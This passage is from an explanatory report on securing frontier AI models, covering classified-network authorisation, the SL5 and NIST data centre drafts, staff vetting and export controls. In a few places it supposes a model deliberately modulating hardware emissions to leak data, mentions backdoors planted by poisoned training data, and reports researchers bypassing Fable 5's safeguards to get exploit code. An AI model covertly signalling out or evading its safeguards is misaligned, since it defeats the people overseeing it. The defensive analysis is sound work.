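3. They carry it across on an approved drive, or send it through a device that lets data travel in only one direction.
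4. On the classified side, they calculate the fingerprint again and compare the two.

Matching fingerprints prove that nobody altered the model file in transit, but the model may still be unsafe. Someone could have planted a hidden behaviour during training, and a virus scanner can't find that in billions of numbers. Files in some weight formats can also run code when a computer loads them, so a format that stores only numbers is safer.

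Larkfield would have to repeat the transfer for every new version of the model and for the software around it. Some of that software may be designed to check a licence or verify an update over the internet. Contractors asked for guidance in March on this kind of problem with software licences and firmware for encryption equipment.

Moving information out is harder because staff have to treat prompts, answers and error logs as classified. A developer without cleared engineers therefore has to reproduce any fault with unclassified examples.

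### How Claude reached classified networks

Anthropic's Claude has the best-documented path to authorisation of any frontier model. In November 2024 Anthropic, the data analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that Claude would be available to US defence and intelligence agencies in Palantir's platform, which was already authorised at Impact Level 6. Claude could therefore inherit the controls that Palantir and Amazon already operated, and Anthropic didn't have to build its own secret-level cloud.

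In summer 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to military and civilian staff. According to DefenseScoop, Claude was then the only model from the platform's original partners that the Pentagon also used in classified work.

Claude was still used in national security work after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. In June, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, in Breaking Defense, reported that the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos, a more advanced model. Trump's memorandum allows agencies to grant waivers of up to a year for companies whose contracts they would otherwise have to end.

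These are the dates on which the companies and the Pentagon announced their plans, so the gaps between them don't show how long the security review took. Agencies don't normally publish authorisations for classified systems, so outsiders can't tell when an official authorised Claude or on what conditions.

### Which models are there now

The eight companies that the Pentagon named in May 2026 have agreed to put their technology on its classified networks, but these agreements do not amount to authorisation. DefenseScoop asked the department which of the companies already had full authorisation for those networks and got no answer. The companies are therefore best described as approved suppliers, and some of their models may still be awaiting authorisation.

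Some of the eight companies are included mainly for their infrastructure. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, distinguished between companies with proprietary models, suppliers of open-source ones, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil by May, but the platform runs at Level 5, which is unclassified, so this figure doesn't measure how widely staff use AI on classified networks.

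The department said the companies would provide "resources" for deployment at Levels 6 and 7, without giving a number of cleared staff. When OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, it promised cleared engineers to work with the government and said cleared safety researchers would stay involved, but it also gave no numbers.

Michael said the department had learned from its dispute with Anthropic that relying on a single supplier was irresponsible. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that having several models would also let staff compare their answers and learn their limits. But someone has to test, transfer and update each extra model on every network, and a shared cloud removes only part of that work.

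### The order to move faster

NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their procurement processes so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The aim is to close the gap between the AI available to the public and that available to national security staff. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a growing view in the White House that these agencies are adopting frontier models too slowly.

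The order covers how agencies buy models but sets no time limit for an authorising official's decision. An agency could follow it, sign a contract within weeks of a model's release and still wait months to use the model on a classified network. Another part of the memorandum may do more to shorten that wait. It tells agencies to set up joint exchanges for data and models that several networks can use. If officials accept each other's tests, an agency could take a model from the exchange without repeating all the work.

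The 120 days ran out in early October 2026. No agency appears to have said publicly whether it met the deadline.

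## Security standards for AI data centres outside the classified system

Larkfield's four approvals cover only its own copy of the language model and the documents the model processes. The model's developer keeps the original weights in a commercial data centre that may not need government security approval, because the government doesn't own or control the weights and so can't classify them. A spy who wants only the weights can attack that site instead of Larkfield's guarded hall.

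No official standard specifies how well the developer should guard that site. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, states that AI data centres still lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices. Several groups are now trying to develop them, and the most demanding proposal comes from the industry.

### RAND's five levels

People who work on the security of model weights often use a scale from the research organisation RAND. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

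| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state-level hacking organisation on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
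| 5 | The most capable such organisations on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to keep out, but not what it has to build to do so. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has begun to work this out for Level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its first draft, version 0.1, published in March 2026. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators worked on the technical side. The contributors include the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, though according to the draft, being thanked in it doesn't imply endorsement.

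The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff programmes, because the task force wants AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It builds on the NIST catalogue of controls that Larkfield used for its authorisation, and lists what a company would have to add.

Thiergart and colleagues' intended customer is a company whose models can do most of its AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to keep the model off the internet. A company that wants to offer the same model to the public would have to keep another copy of the weights somewhere less secure. Each company decides for itself which of its models are capable enough to need Level 5.

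### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

Under the draft, a company develops, trains and runs its most capable models on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network can include several buildings, but traffic between them has to pass through two successive encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Government contractors can use encryptors that the National Security Agency has certified. Other companies have to use commercial devices that meet a lower standard, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether these would withstand an attack by a state.

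The network contains smaller, stricter zones called weight enclaves. Any work that needs direct access to the weights has to happen there, including training, running the model and studying its internal workings. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

A researcher with an idea for a new training method can try it freely on a smaller model in the wider network, but must have her code tested and signed before she can use it on the company's best model. This requirement is tolerable for a training run that lasts months, but it is a heavier burden on researchers who study how a model works internally, because they usually run many small experiments and adjust each one after seeing the last result.

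Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Staff would have to carry large data transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. These restrictions conflict with how some companies already train models. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train a single model across them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might instead exchange drives once a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that training across several sites may be infeasible.

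An isolated network still needs data from outside, and an attacker can plant material in training data to corrupt a model or give it a hidden behaviour. The draft requires companies to hold all incoming data in a separate area and screen it before letting it into the network. But nobody knows how to detect such material reliably, and the draft itself states that the best available methods aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

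Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep model weights secret even if an attacker controls the server around them. Current chips don't yet meet this standard. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and manufacturers generally don't promise that the protection will withstand someone with physical access to the hardware. Chip security features take years to design, so AI companies need to ask for them well before they place an order.

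### How long a theft would take

The last defence is a limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it still works if an attacker controls all the software and nobody has noticed the break-in.

The draft doesn't set a figure for the limit, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attacker the company expects. A one-terabyte set of weights is 8 trillion bits, so the time in seconds to transfer it at the limit is 8 trillion divided by the limit in bits per second.

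| Assumed limit | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second (a fast data centre link) | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

At 1 megabit per second, the company would have three months to notice the theft, and by then it might have a newer model. These times assume that the thief can use the whole connection. A thief who used only a tenth of it, to hide the weights among normal traffic, would need two and a half years.

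The thief can also shrink the file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and cutting that to 4, with some loss of quality, would reduce the 93 days to 23. A company therefore has to base its limit on the smallest version of the model worth stealing.

A strict bandwidth limit also hinders legitimate work. Models produce text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second, or the output of about 300 copies of a model that each write 100 tokens per second. A company running thousands of copies at once as AI researchers would need more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding the models' intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the results, but staff would then have to work inside the enclave to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

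The limit doesn't protect research secrets, which can be short enough to pass through in a fraction of a second even at the slowest speed in the table. The draft also notes that rivals could learn from a model's outputs, for example by training their own model on its answers (distillation). The limit slows this but doesn't prevent it.

### Shielded racks

The draft requires companies to house a weight enclave's servers in shielded racks that reduce electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The racks add a second layer of shielding to the building's own. Thiergart and colleagues worry that spies could pick up the signals with antennas, and that an advanced model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send a message out.

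Every 10 decibels divides a signal's power by ten, so 100 decibels divides it by ten billion. If the equipment in a rack gave off one watt of stray signals, a tenth of a billionth of a watt would escape.

The strength of a radio signal is proportional to the square root of its power, so the shielding reduces it by a factor of 100,000. In open air, strength is also inversely proportional to distance, so a receiver that could pick up an unshielded rack from a kilometre away would have to come within a centimetre of a shielded one. The distance rule isn't accurate that close to the source, but the eavesdropper would clearly have to be in the hall, beside the rack.

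Even a small fault can greatly reduce this level of protection. If a worn door seal let through one millionth of the power, the rack would provide 60 decibels instead of 100, and the same receiver would work from a metre away. The openings for power cables and coolant pipes could also leak. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether companies need the full 100 decibels or whether a weaker and presumably cheaper specification would be enough.

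### When a company accredits its own building

Under the draft, the rooms that hold the network must meet part of ICD 705, which sets the rules for SCIFs. How much of it applies depends on whether the company wants to protect only against theft of weights and encryption keys or also against sabotage and theft of research. Some requirements are stricter than those for an ordinary SCIF. For example, cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure area need a protected conduit even if the traffic is encrypted.

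The main difference is who approves the result. A government official decides whether to accredit Larkfield's SCIF. Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager decides, and company vetting replaces government clearances.

Unlike a government official, who has nothing to lose if a hall opens late, a chief security officer works for executives who may be losing millions of dollars for each week the chips sit idle, and who can replace an officer they find too strict. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation".

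Self-approval has some advantages. The security officer knows the site better than a visiting inspector, and doesn't have the backlog that can keep contractors waiting more than a year for a SCIF. The government now allows it in a limited form, letting contractors approve their own open storage areas. But those contractors follow DCSA's procedures, and DCSA can revoke their facility clearance if they don't protect classified information. A private AI laboratory that approved a badly built hall under the SL5 draft would face no such penalty.

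*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examined seven US regimes that make companies follow security standards, in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that the regimes depended on a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, checks on whether companies meet them, and ways to enforce them. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and there were more gaps in security.

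Of the items on that list, the SL5 draft provides little beyond the requirements. The company checks its own compliance, and nobody can punish it for failing. RAND's findings, which come from case studies and interviews, suggest that good requirements alone aren't enough, but they can't show how much safer an independent inspector would make a data centre.

Outside auditing would be an improvement. One option in the RAND study is an industry body that sends independent auditors to its members, publishes a register of those that pass and removes those that stop complying. Companies could still decline to join, and the body might keep its requirements lenient to attract them. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to achieve only a "medium-low" level of security.

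In September 2026, six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). They promised internal controls, an internal team to test those controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The controls are meant to detect dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and to stop models from breaking into other systems. The auditor would assess these measures rather than data centre security, and could approve them all without visiting a data centre.

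Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, whose companies run many of the data centres that AI developers use, attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. Each company can presumably choose its own.

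The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the auditors do serious work on the models, it would be fairly easy to extend their job to the buildings and networks that hold the models.

### What existing standards miss

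Data centre operators already follow many security standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study of the most widely used ones by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that they work well in the settings they were written for, but that none was designed for training frontier models. The study considered only the simplest case, a data centre in which one company trains its own models.

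Companies traditionally put their strongest defences at the edge of the network and inspect what goes in and out. In a training cluster, most of the traffic is between chips inside the building, and there is too much of it for ordinary inspection tools. An intruder who is already inside the network may therefore go unnoticed.

The standards also leave a gap around checkpoints, the copies of an unfinished model that a company saves regularly during a long training run so that it can resume after a fault. They treat these files much like any other backup, but an attacker who steals a late checkpoint gets most of the value of the finished weights, and can sabotage the rest of the run by altering one.

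The study also warns about the separate network that administrators use to control the machines. Each server has a small processor that lets administrators remotely restart it, update its firmware and monitor its temperature. These processors keep working even when the server's operating system is off, so an attacker who takes over this network could control the whole cluster without touching the software that security staff normally watch.

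Responding to an attack is also harder at an AI data centre than at an ordinary company, which can disconnect a suspicious server and investigate. Stopping a training run wastes expensive computing time, so managers have a reason to keep going until they are sure something is wrong.

The Foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's existing catalogue instead of writing a new standard. Thiergart and colleagues built their draft the same way. In the meantime, the Foundation wants companies to give model checkpoints and the administrators' network their strictest protection.

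### NIST's draft

NIST began its own work because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson started from NIST's existing guidance for supercomputers, which resemble AI data centres in many ways, and looked for threats that the guidance doesn't cover.

Many of the differences between supercomputers and AI data centres come from who uses them. Scientists run simulations on a supercomputer, whereas an AI data centre may answer requests from the public and retrieve outside documents while doing so. Anyone who can send a prompt can try to manipulate the model or copy it by distillation. Several customers may also share the same chips, and if the operator doesn't clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data.

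Shared data centres also create what the draft calls a three-way "trust dilemma". The customer wants to keep its data private, the developer wants to protect its weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from either of them. If Larkfield ran another firm's model in its ordinary data centres, it would need to convince the developer that Larkfield's technicians couldn't copy the weights. The draft suggests chips that keep data encrypted and isolated even from the operator, but the doubts about current chips in the SL5 document apply here too.

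Guo and Tomlinson agree with Thiergart that AI agents now count as insiders. They also mention that some high-security data centres can limit the speed of traffic in and out, but they don't say how strict the limit should be. Their recommendations are generally broad: logging user prompts and model responses, continually verifying every user and device, and requiring a person's approval before a new model goes into service.

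An operator therefore couldn't use the draft as a checklist, because its stated purpose is only to prepare for later guidelines. It covers just the computing environment, and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a separate initiative. NIST's work doesn't yet include most of what ICD 705 and personnel clearances cover in the classified system.

The NIST draft is voluntary for private companies, at least for now. Lawyers at Wiley, writing on Mondaq, warned that voluntary NIST documents have often ended up in government contracts, as the agency's main catalogue of controls did. They advised companies to ask for flexibility during the public comment period, which ran from 27 July to 25 September 2026. They also noted that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, customers and model owners but assigns most of the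 work to operators, who therefore had the most reason to comment.

### What the White House ordered

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, contains two orders that could affect the security of AI data centres. The first gave his science adviser and budget director 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to draw up a roadmap for providing national security agencies with enough advanced computing power. The roadmap should include new high-security AI facilities and an AI test range.

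The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as "driving the buildout" of these facilities, but the memorandum orders only a plan and makes at least the test range conditional on funding from Congress. The facilities would serve government agencies, so they wouldn't make the private data centres where companies train their models more secure.

The second order gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. According to the White House, the agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks with the companies, help vet staff, and improve the physical and digital security of data centres. They may also give AI companies the kind of technical support that defence contractors already get.

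Both deadlines have passed, and the government does not appear to have published a roadmap. It may have written one, since the memorandum doesn't require publication and much of the content would be sensitive. It is also unclear whether the agencies have set up the partnerships. A company might not want to announce that it is getting help from the National Security Agency, but without an announcement, outsiders can't tell which companies are taking part or whether their security has improved.

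If the partnerships do exist, the agencies might be able to tell an AI company which foreign intelligence service is targeting it and how. The company doesn't know this itself, and no private standard can provide it. But the companies that volunteer are likely to be those that already take security seriously.

### Voluntary or compulsory

The basic argument for compulsory rules is that the developer pays for security while other people bear much of the harm from a theft. If a hostile state steals a model that is good at hacking, the victims will include hospitals and power companies that had no say in how the developer guarded it. Competition makes this worse, because a laboratory that spends a year building shielded halls may fall behind one that doesn't.

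Voluntary standards also do not require the least careful company to improve its security. If five laboratories have models of similar ability and four of them reach Level 5, a spy will target the fifth. Only a mandatory rule that covers all of them can address this problem.

Mitch and colleagues compared and rated four approaches, from a law that covers every developer of high-risk models to self-regulation with some government help.

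| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforced by a government regulator | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the team's judgements about regimes that don't exist yet. They are plausible, but the regimes could differ less in practice. A regulator with too few inspectors might achieve less than a well-run industry body, whose members helped write the rules and might be more willing to follow them.

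Selling to the government is the condition that would make the developer of Larkfield's model subject to security standards. The agency could refuse to use the model until an outside assessor had checked the developer's own data centre. This requirement would not cover a laboratory that had no government customers or decided the contracts weren't worth the trouble. Officials would have to keep the requirements mild enough that developers still wanted to sell to the government.

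Opponents of compulsory rules worry that strict requirements could be costly, shut out small firms, and slow American companies while foreign rivals carry on. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the White House's AI task force, made a similar point about slowing AI development in general, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But he also said the government wouldn't simply wait for companies to report on themselves, and the task force is considering how officials could verify the companies' claims.

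A more practical objection is that there is no finished standard to enforce. The SL5 draft has no figure for its bandwidth limit, may require more shielding than companies need, and depends on chips that nobody sells. NIST has only begun work on its document. If Congress made either document compulsory now, companies might spend billions of dollars on the wrong protections. The government would also need inspectors who understand AI data halls, and it already struggles to accredit SCIFs on time.

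This objection is a good reason not to write the SL5 draft into law, but it doesn't apply to every kind of rule. The RAND team's version of a government regime includes security incident reporting, whistleblower protection and government teams that try to break in. None of these requires knowing how many decibels a rack should block. Congress could apply them only to the few companies with the most capable models, which would address much of the concern about cost.

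Waiting for a complete standard also has a drawback. Companies are now building data centres that they will use for years, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that the requirements in their draft can't be added at short notice. A shielding rule issued in 2029 would be of little use for a hall that opened in 2027, unless the company was willing to shut it and rebuild the walls.

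## Vetting staff at private AI laboratories

A shielded hall doesn't protect a model from the engineers who work there. Under the SL5 draft, a company vets those engineers itself and has to judge which of them might steal a model, although it lacks most of the records and legal powers that DCSA has.

### What an employer can check

With a candidate's consent, a US employer can look up criminal and credit records, confirm degrees and past jobs, and talk to references. It can check the candidate's name against public sanctions lists and search for companies the candidate has founded. Once the candidate starts work, the employer can log what they do on its systems.

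A private employer can't search intelligence agencies' files. It can dismiss someone who lied on a form, but the lie isn't normally a federal crime, whereas lying on the SF-86, the government's security clearance form, is. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) wrote that foreign organisations have no legal duty to disclose state backing or the people they recruit. A technology company therefore can't tell whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies defend themselves against economic espionage.

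Most frontier AI laboratories are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies if an employer uses a third party's investigative report on a candidate. As Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains, the employer must describe the inquiry in writing, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report.

In an ordinary background check, the copy protects the candidate, who can point out that a conviction belongs to someone with the same name. But in a counterintelligence check, it could show a spy what the investigators know. Lyons told the senators that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all. The law doesn't forbid the check, but a company may well decide not to commission a report it would have to hand over.

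### SL5's five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. Level 1 covers ordinary corporate access, and Level 5 covers the custodians of model weights. The draft leaves the exact boundaries between levels to a separate framework document.

| Level | Vetting | What the employee agrees to |
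|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months | Standard nondisclosure agreement and monitoring |
| 2 | Disclosure form and somewhat deeper checks | As Level 1 |
| 3 | Deeper checks again | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel; needing a second person's approval for some actions |
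| 5 | As Level 4 or deeper, repeated every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The form is a "Private SF-86", which resembles the government's questionnaire, but the company can check the answers only against sources that private firms may lawfully use. The rescreening intervals for the lowest and highest levels differ by only five months, so the main difference between levels is how thoroughly the company investigates. The company also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behaviour causes concern.

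Monitoring ranges from occasional criminal checks and account audits at the lower levels to close observation of everything a weight custodian does on the most restricted systems. The insider threat team includes lawyers and human resources staff because some insiders give warning signs that would not appear in computer logs, such as repeated conflicts with colleagues. The team can suspend someone's access while it investigates.

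Two people must approve critical operations on the most capable models. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the rooms that hold the isolated network. Only Level 5 staff may enter those rooms without an escort. A Level 4 employee or a visiting repair technician needs a Level 5 escort throughout.

This escort rule could be awkward for research. The draft puts every access point to the isolated network inside these rooms, so a researcher working there on the best model needs either Level 5 vetting or an escort. A laboratory would have to vet much of its research staff to the same level as its weight custodians, or have the custodians spend much of the day escorting researchers.

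Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they aren't sure it is strong enough. They don't know how to screen foreign citizens and overseas offices to an equivalent standard, or whether the strict privacy laws in California and Illinois would let companies do the monitoring. They think laboratories may need government help to keep out spies from the most capable states.

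### Three jobs at one laboratory

Suppose the developer of Larkfield's model adopts the draft. Its payroll accountant uses only the public version of the model and would probably be at Level 1. She fills in the form, passes a criminal records check and signs a nondisclosure agreement. She can't steal the weights, but her files show who works on what and how much they earn, which a foreign recruiter would find useful.

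One of the developer's researchers tests unreleased models for dangerous knowledge. He can ask a model anything but can't copy it. His access suggests Level 3 or 4, although the escort rule might put him at Level 5. Just Security recommends reviewing such a researcher's "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with government agents. The developer should also log his prompts and the model's answers.

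An engineer who maintains checkpoint storage could copy the weights, so she belongs at Level 5. The developer interviews her and her referees, rescreens her every 13 months and monitors her work closely. Just Security proposes applying a version of the government's SEAD-4 guidelines, including those on foreign influence and financial problems, to her and to anyone who can disable a model's safeguards.

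Vetting an engineer works only if the developer judges her correctly. Two-person rules help even if the developer misjudges her, because a spy would still have to deceive or recruit a colleague before she could take anything.

### The theft at Google

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen whom Google hired as an engineer in 2019, of taking hundreds of confidential documents about AI chips to build a startup in China. It found him guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) treats the conviction as the first of its kind.

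When prosecutors first charged Ding, they alleged that he was secretly working with two companies in China while Google employed him (Fortune (2024)). He also applied to a talent plan, a scheme that recruits experts to work for China's benefit. The Justice Department said he promised in his application to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Evidence at trial showed that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations build an AI supercomputer and design chips.

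A check at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, because his crimes came later. Rescreening would have had a better chance. Under the draft, he would have filled in the form again every 13 to 18 months, and once his secret work had begun, he would have had to disclose it or lie about it. He would presumably have lied, but Lyons says Ding openly advertised the stolen designs to investors in China. An investigator who read Chinese could have searched for his name without any classified information and might have found the company he was hiding.

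Monitoring was the most promising check, because few engineers need to take hundreds of confidential documents out of the company's systems, and software can compare what someone copies with what their job requires. The two-person rule for critical operations on models might not have applied, since Ding took documents, not model weights. A ban on Chinese citizens seeing chip designs would have stopped him, but it would also have kept every innocent Chinese colleague from seeing them.

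One conviction doesn't show how common such thefts are. Lyons says the Justice Department brings 10 to 20 economic espionage cases a year, compared with thousands of incidents. He says most victims never report a theft, because publicity can hurt their share price and China may retaliate. If he is right, nobody can know the true number, so his own figure is uncertain too.

### Deemed exports

Employers of foreign researchers also have to follow export law. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The rule therefore covers an engineer from London on a work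 visa but not one from Beijing with a green card.

AI laboratories have trouble knowing what counts as controlled technology. The Biden administration wrote a rule to control the export of some model weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. If a researcher tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon, and it can, the model's answer may still be controlled information.

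Chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities manage the same problem with technology control plans, which set out who may see which technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these export controls, looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Most companies log who opens which file. Just Security recommends that AI laboratories also log prompts and answers, because a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file.

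If a foreign employee needs controlled technology, the company may have to apply for a licence for that employee. BIS reviews the employee's CV and considers the risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users. Until it decides, the employee cannot work with the technology. Licence exceptions cover some technology for citizens of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese citizens.

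Military technology falls under separate rules, and US policy is to deny licences for Chinese citizens in this category. A laboratory can't always predict which rules a model's answer will fall under, so Just Security expects laboratories to exclude Chinese citizens from some weapons-related tests. The excluded staff could still use the models for other work.

### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to whole models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public model with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

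Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign person "wherever located" (News Times, 2026). This covered foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

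Lutnick relied on a law about emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to demand licences for every foreigner. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

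Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Employers can check their employees' immigration status much more easily, and Anthropic had to lock out its foreign staff. A Canadian on a work visa who had helped build Fable 5 could no longer use it.

The administration said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

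Lutnick withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 for another four days, so Anthropic's foreign staff still could not use it during that time, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

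On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls but kept the right to reimpose them. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments concerned vetting foreign staff, which suggests that the government was worried about the safeguards and that the order affected employees only because it was so broad.

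The BIS head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

Lawyers dispute whether Commerce had the power to do this. Releasing technology normally means revealing something like source code, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

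These objections are weaker for staff who handle the weights. Weights are the working model, so giving an engineer access to them probably counts as releasing technology. A letter that covered only those engineers would have been easier to defend in court and would not have affected the public's access.

### The dispute over foreign researchers

Before the letter, administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models altogether, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites. They dropped the idea after the industry objected.

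People who favour tighter limits argue that the Chinese state tempts people to steal and can punish those who refuse. According to Lyons, talent programmes offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, plus housing, laboratory space and shares in a company. He adds that under China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, citizens can go to prison for refusing to cooperate with the government. Even if the state cannot reach an engineer in San Francisco, it can reach her parents in China, so she could be honest when the laboratory hires her and come under pressure five years later.

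Defenders of open hiring point out how much American AI depends on foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that in 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites MacroPolo's talent tracker, which found that 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. China is trying to win these people back. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the June letter would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home, Fortune (2026) reported.

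The 70% figure overstates how many people a ban would directly affect, because many of those researchers are now citizens or permanent residents. Nobody has shown how many of the others would leave. But a ban could easily cause the loss it is meant to prevent, because a researcher who moves to a laboratory in Beijing takes years of knowledge about training methods with her, even if she copies no files.

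A ban on foreign staff would also miss American spies such as Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes, who were US citizens with clearances. Security concerns are a good reason for closer checks on people with access to model weights, but a much weaker reason to keep every foreigner away from every frontier model.

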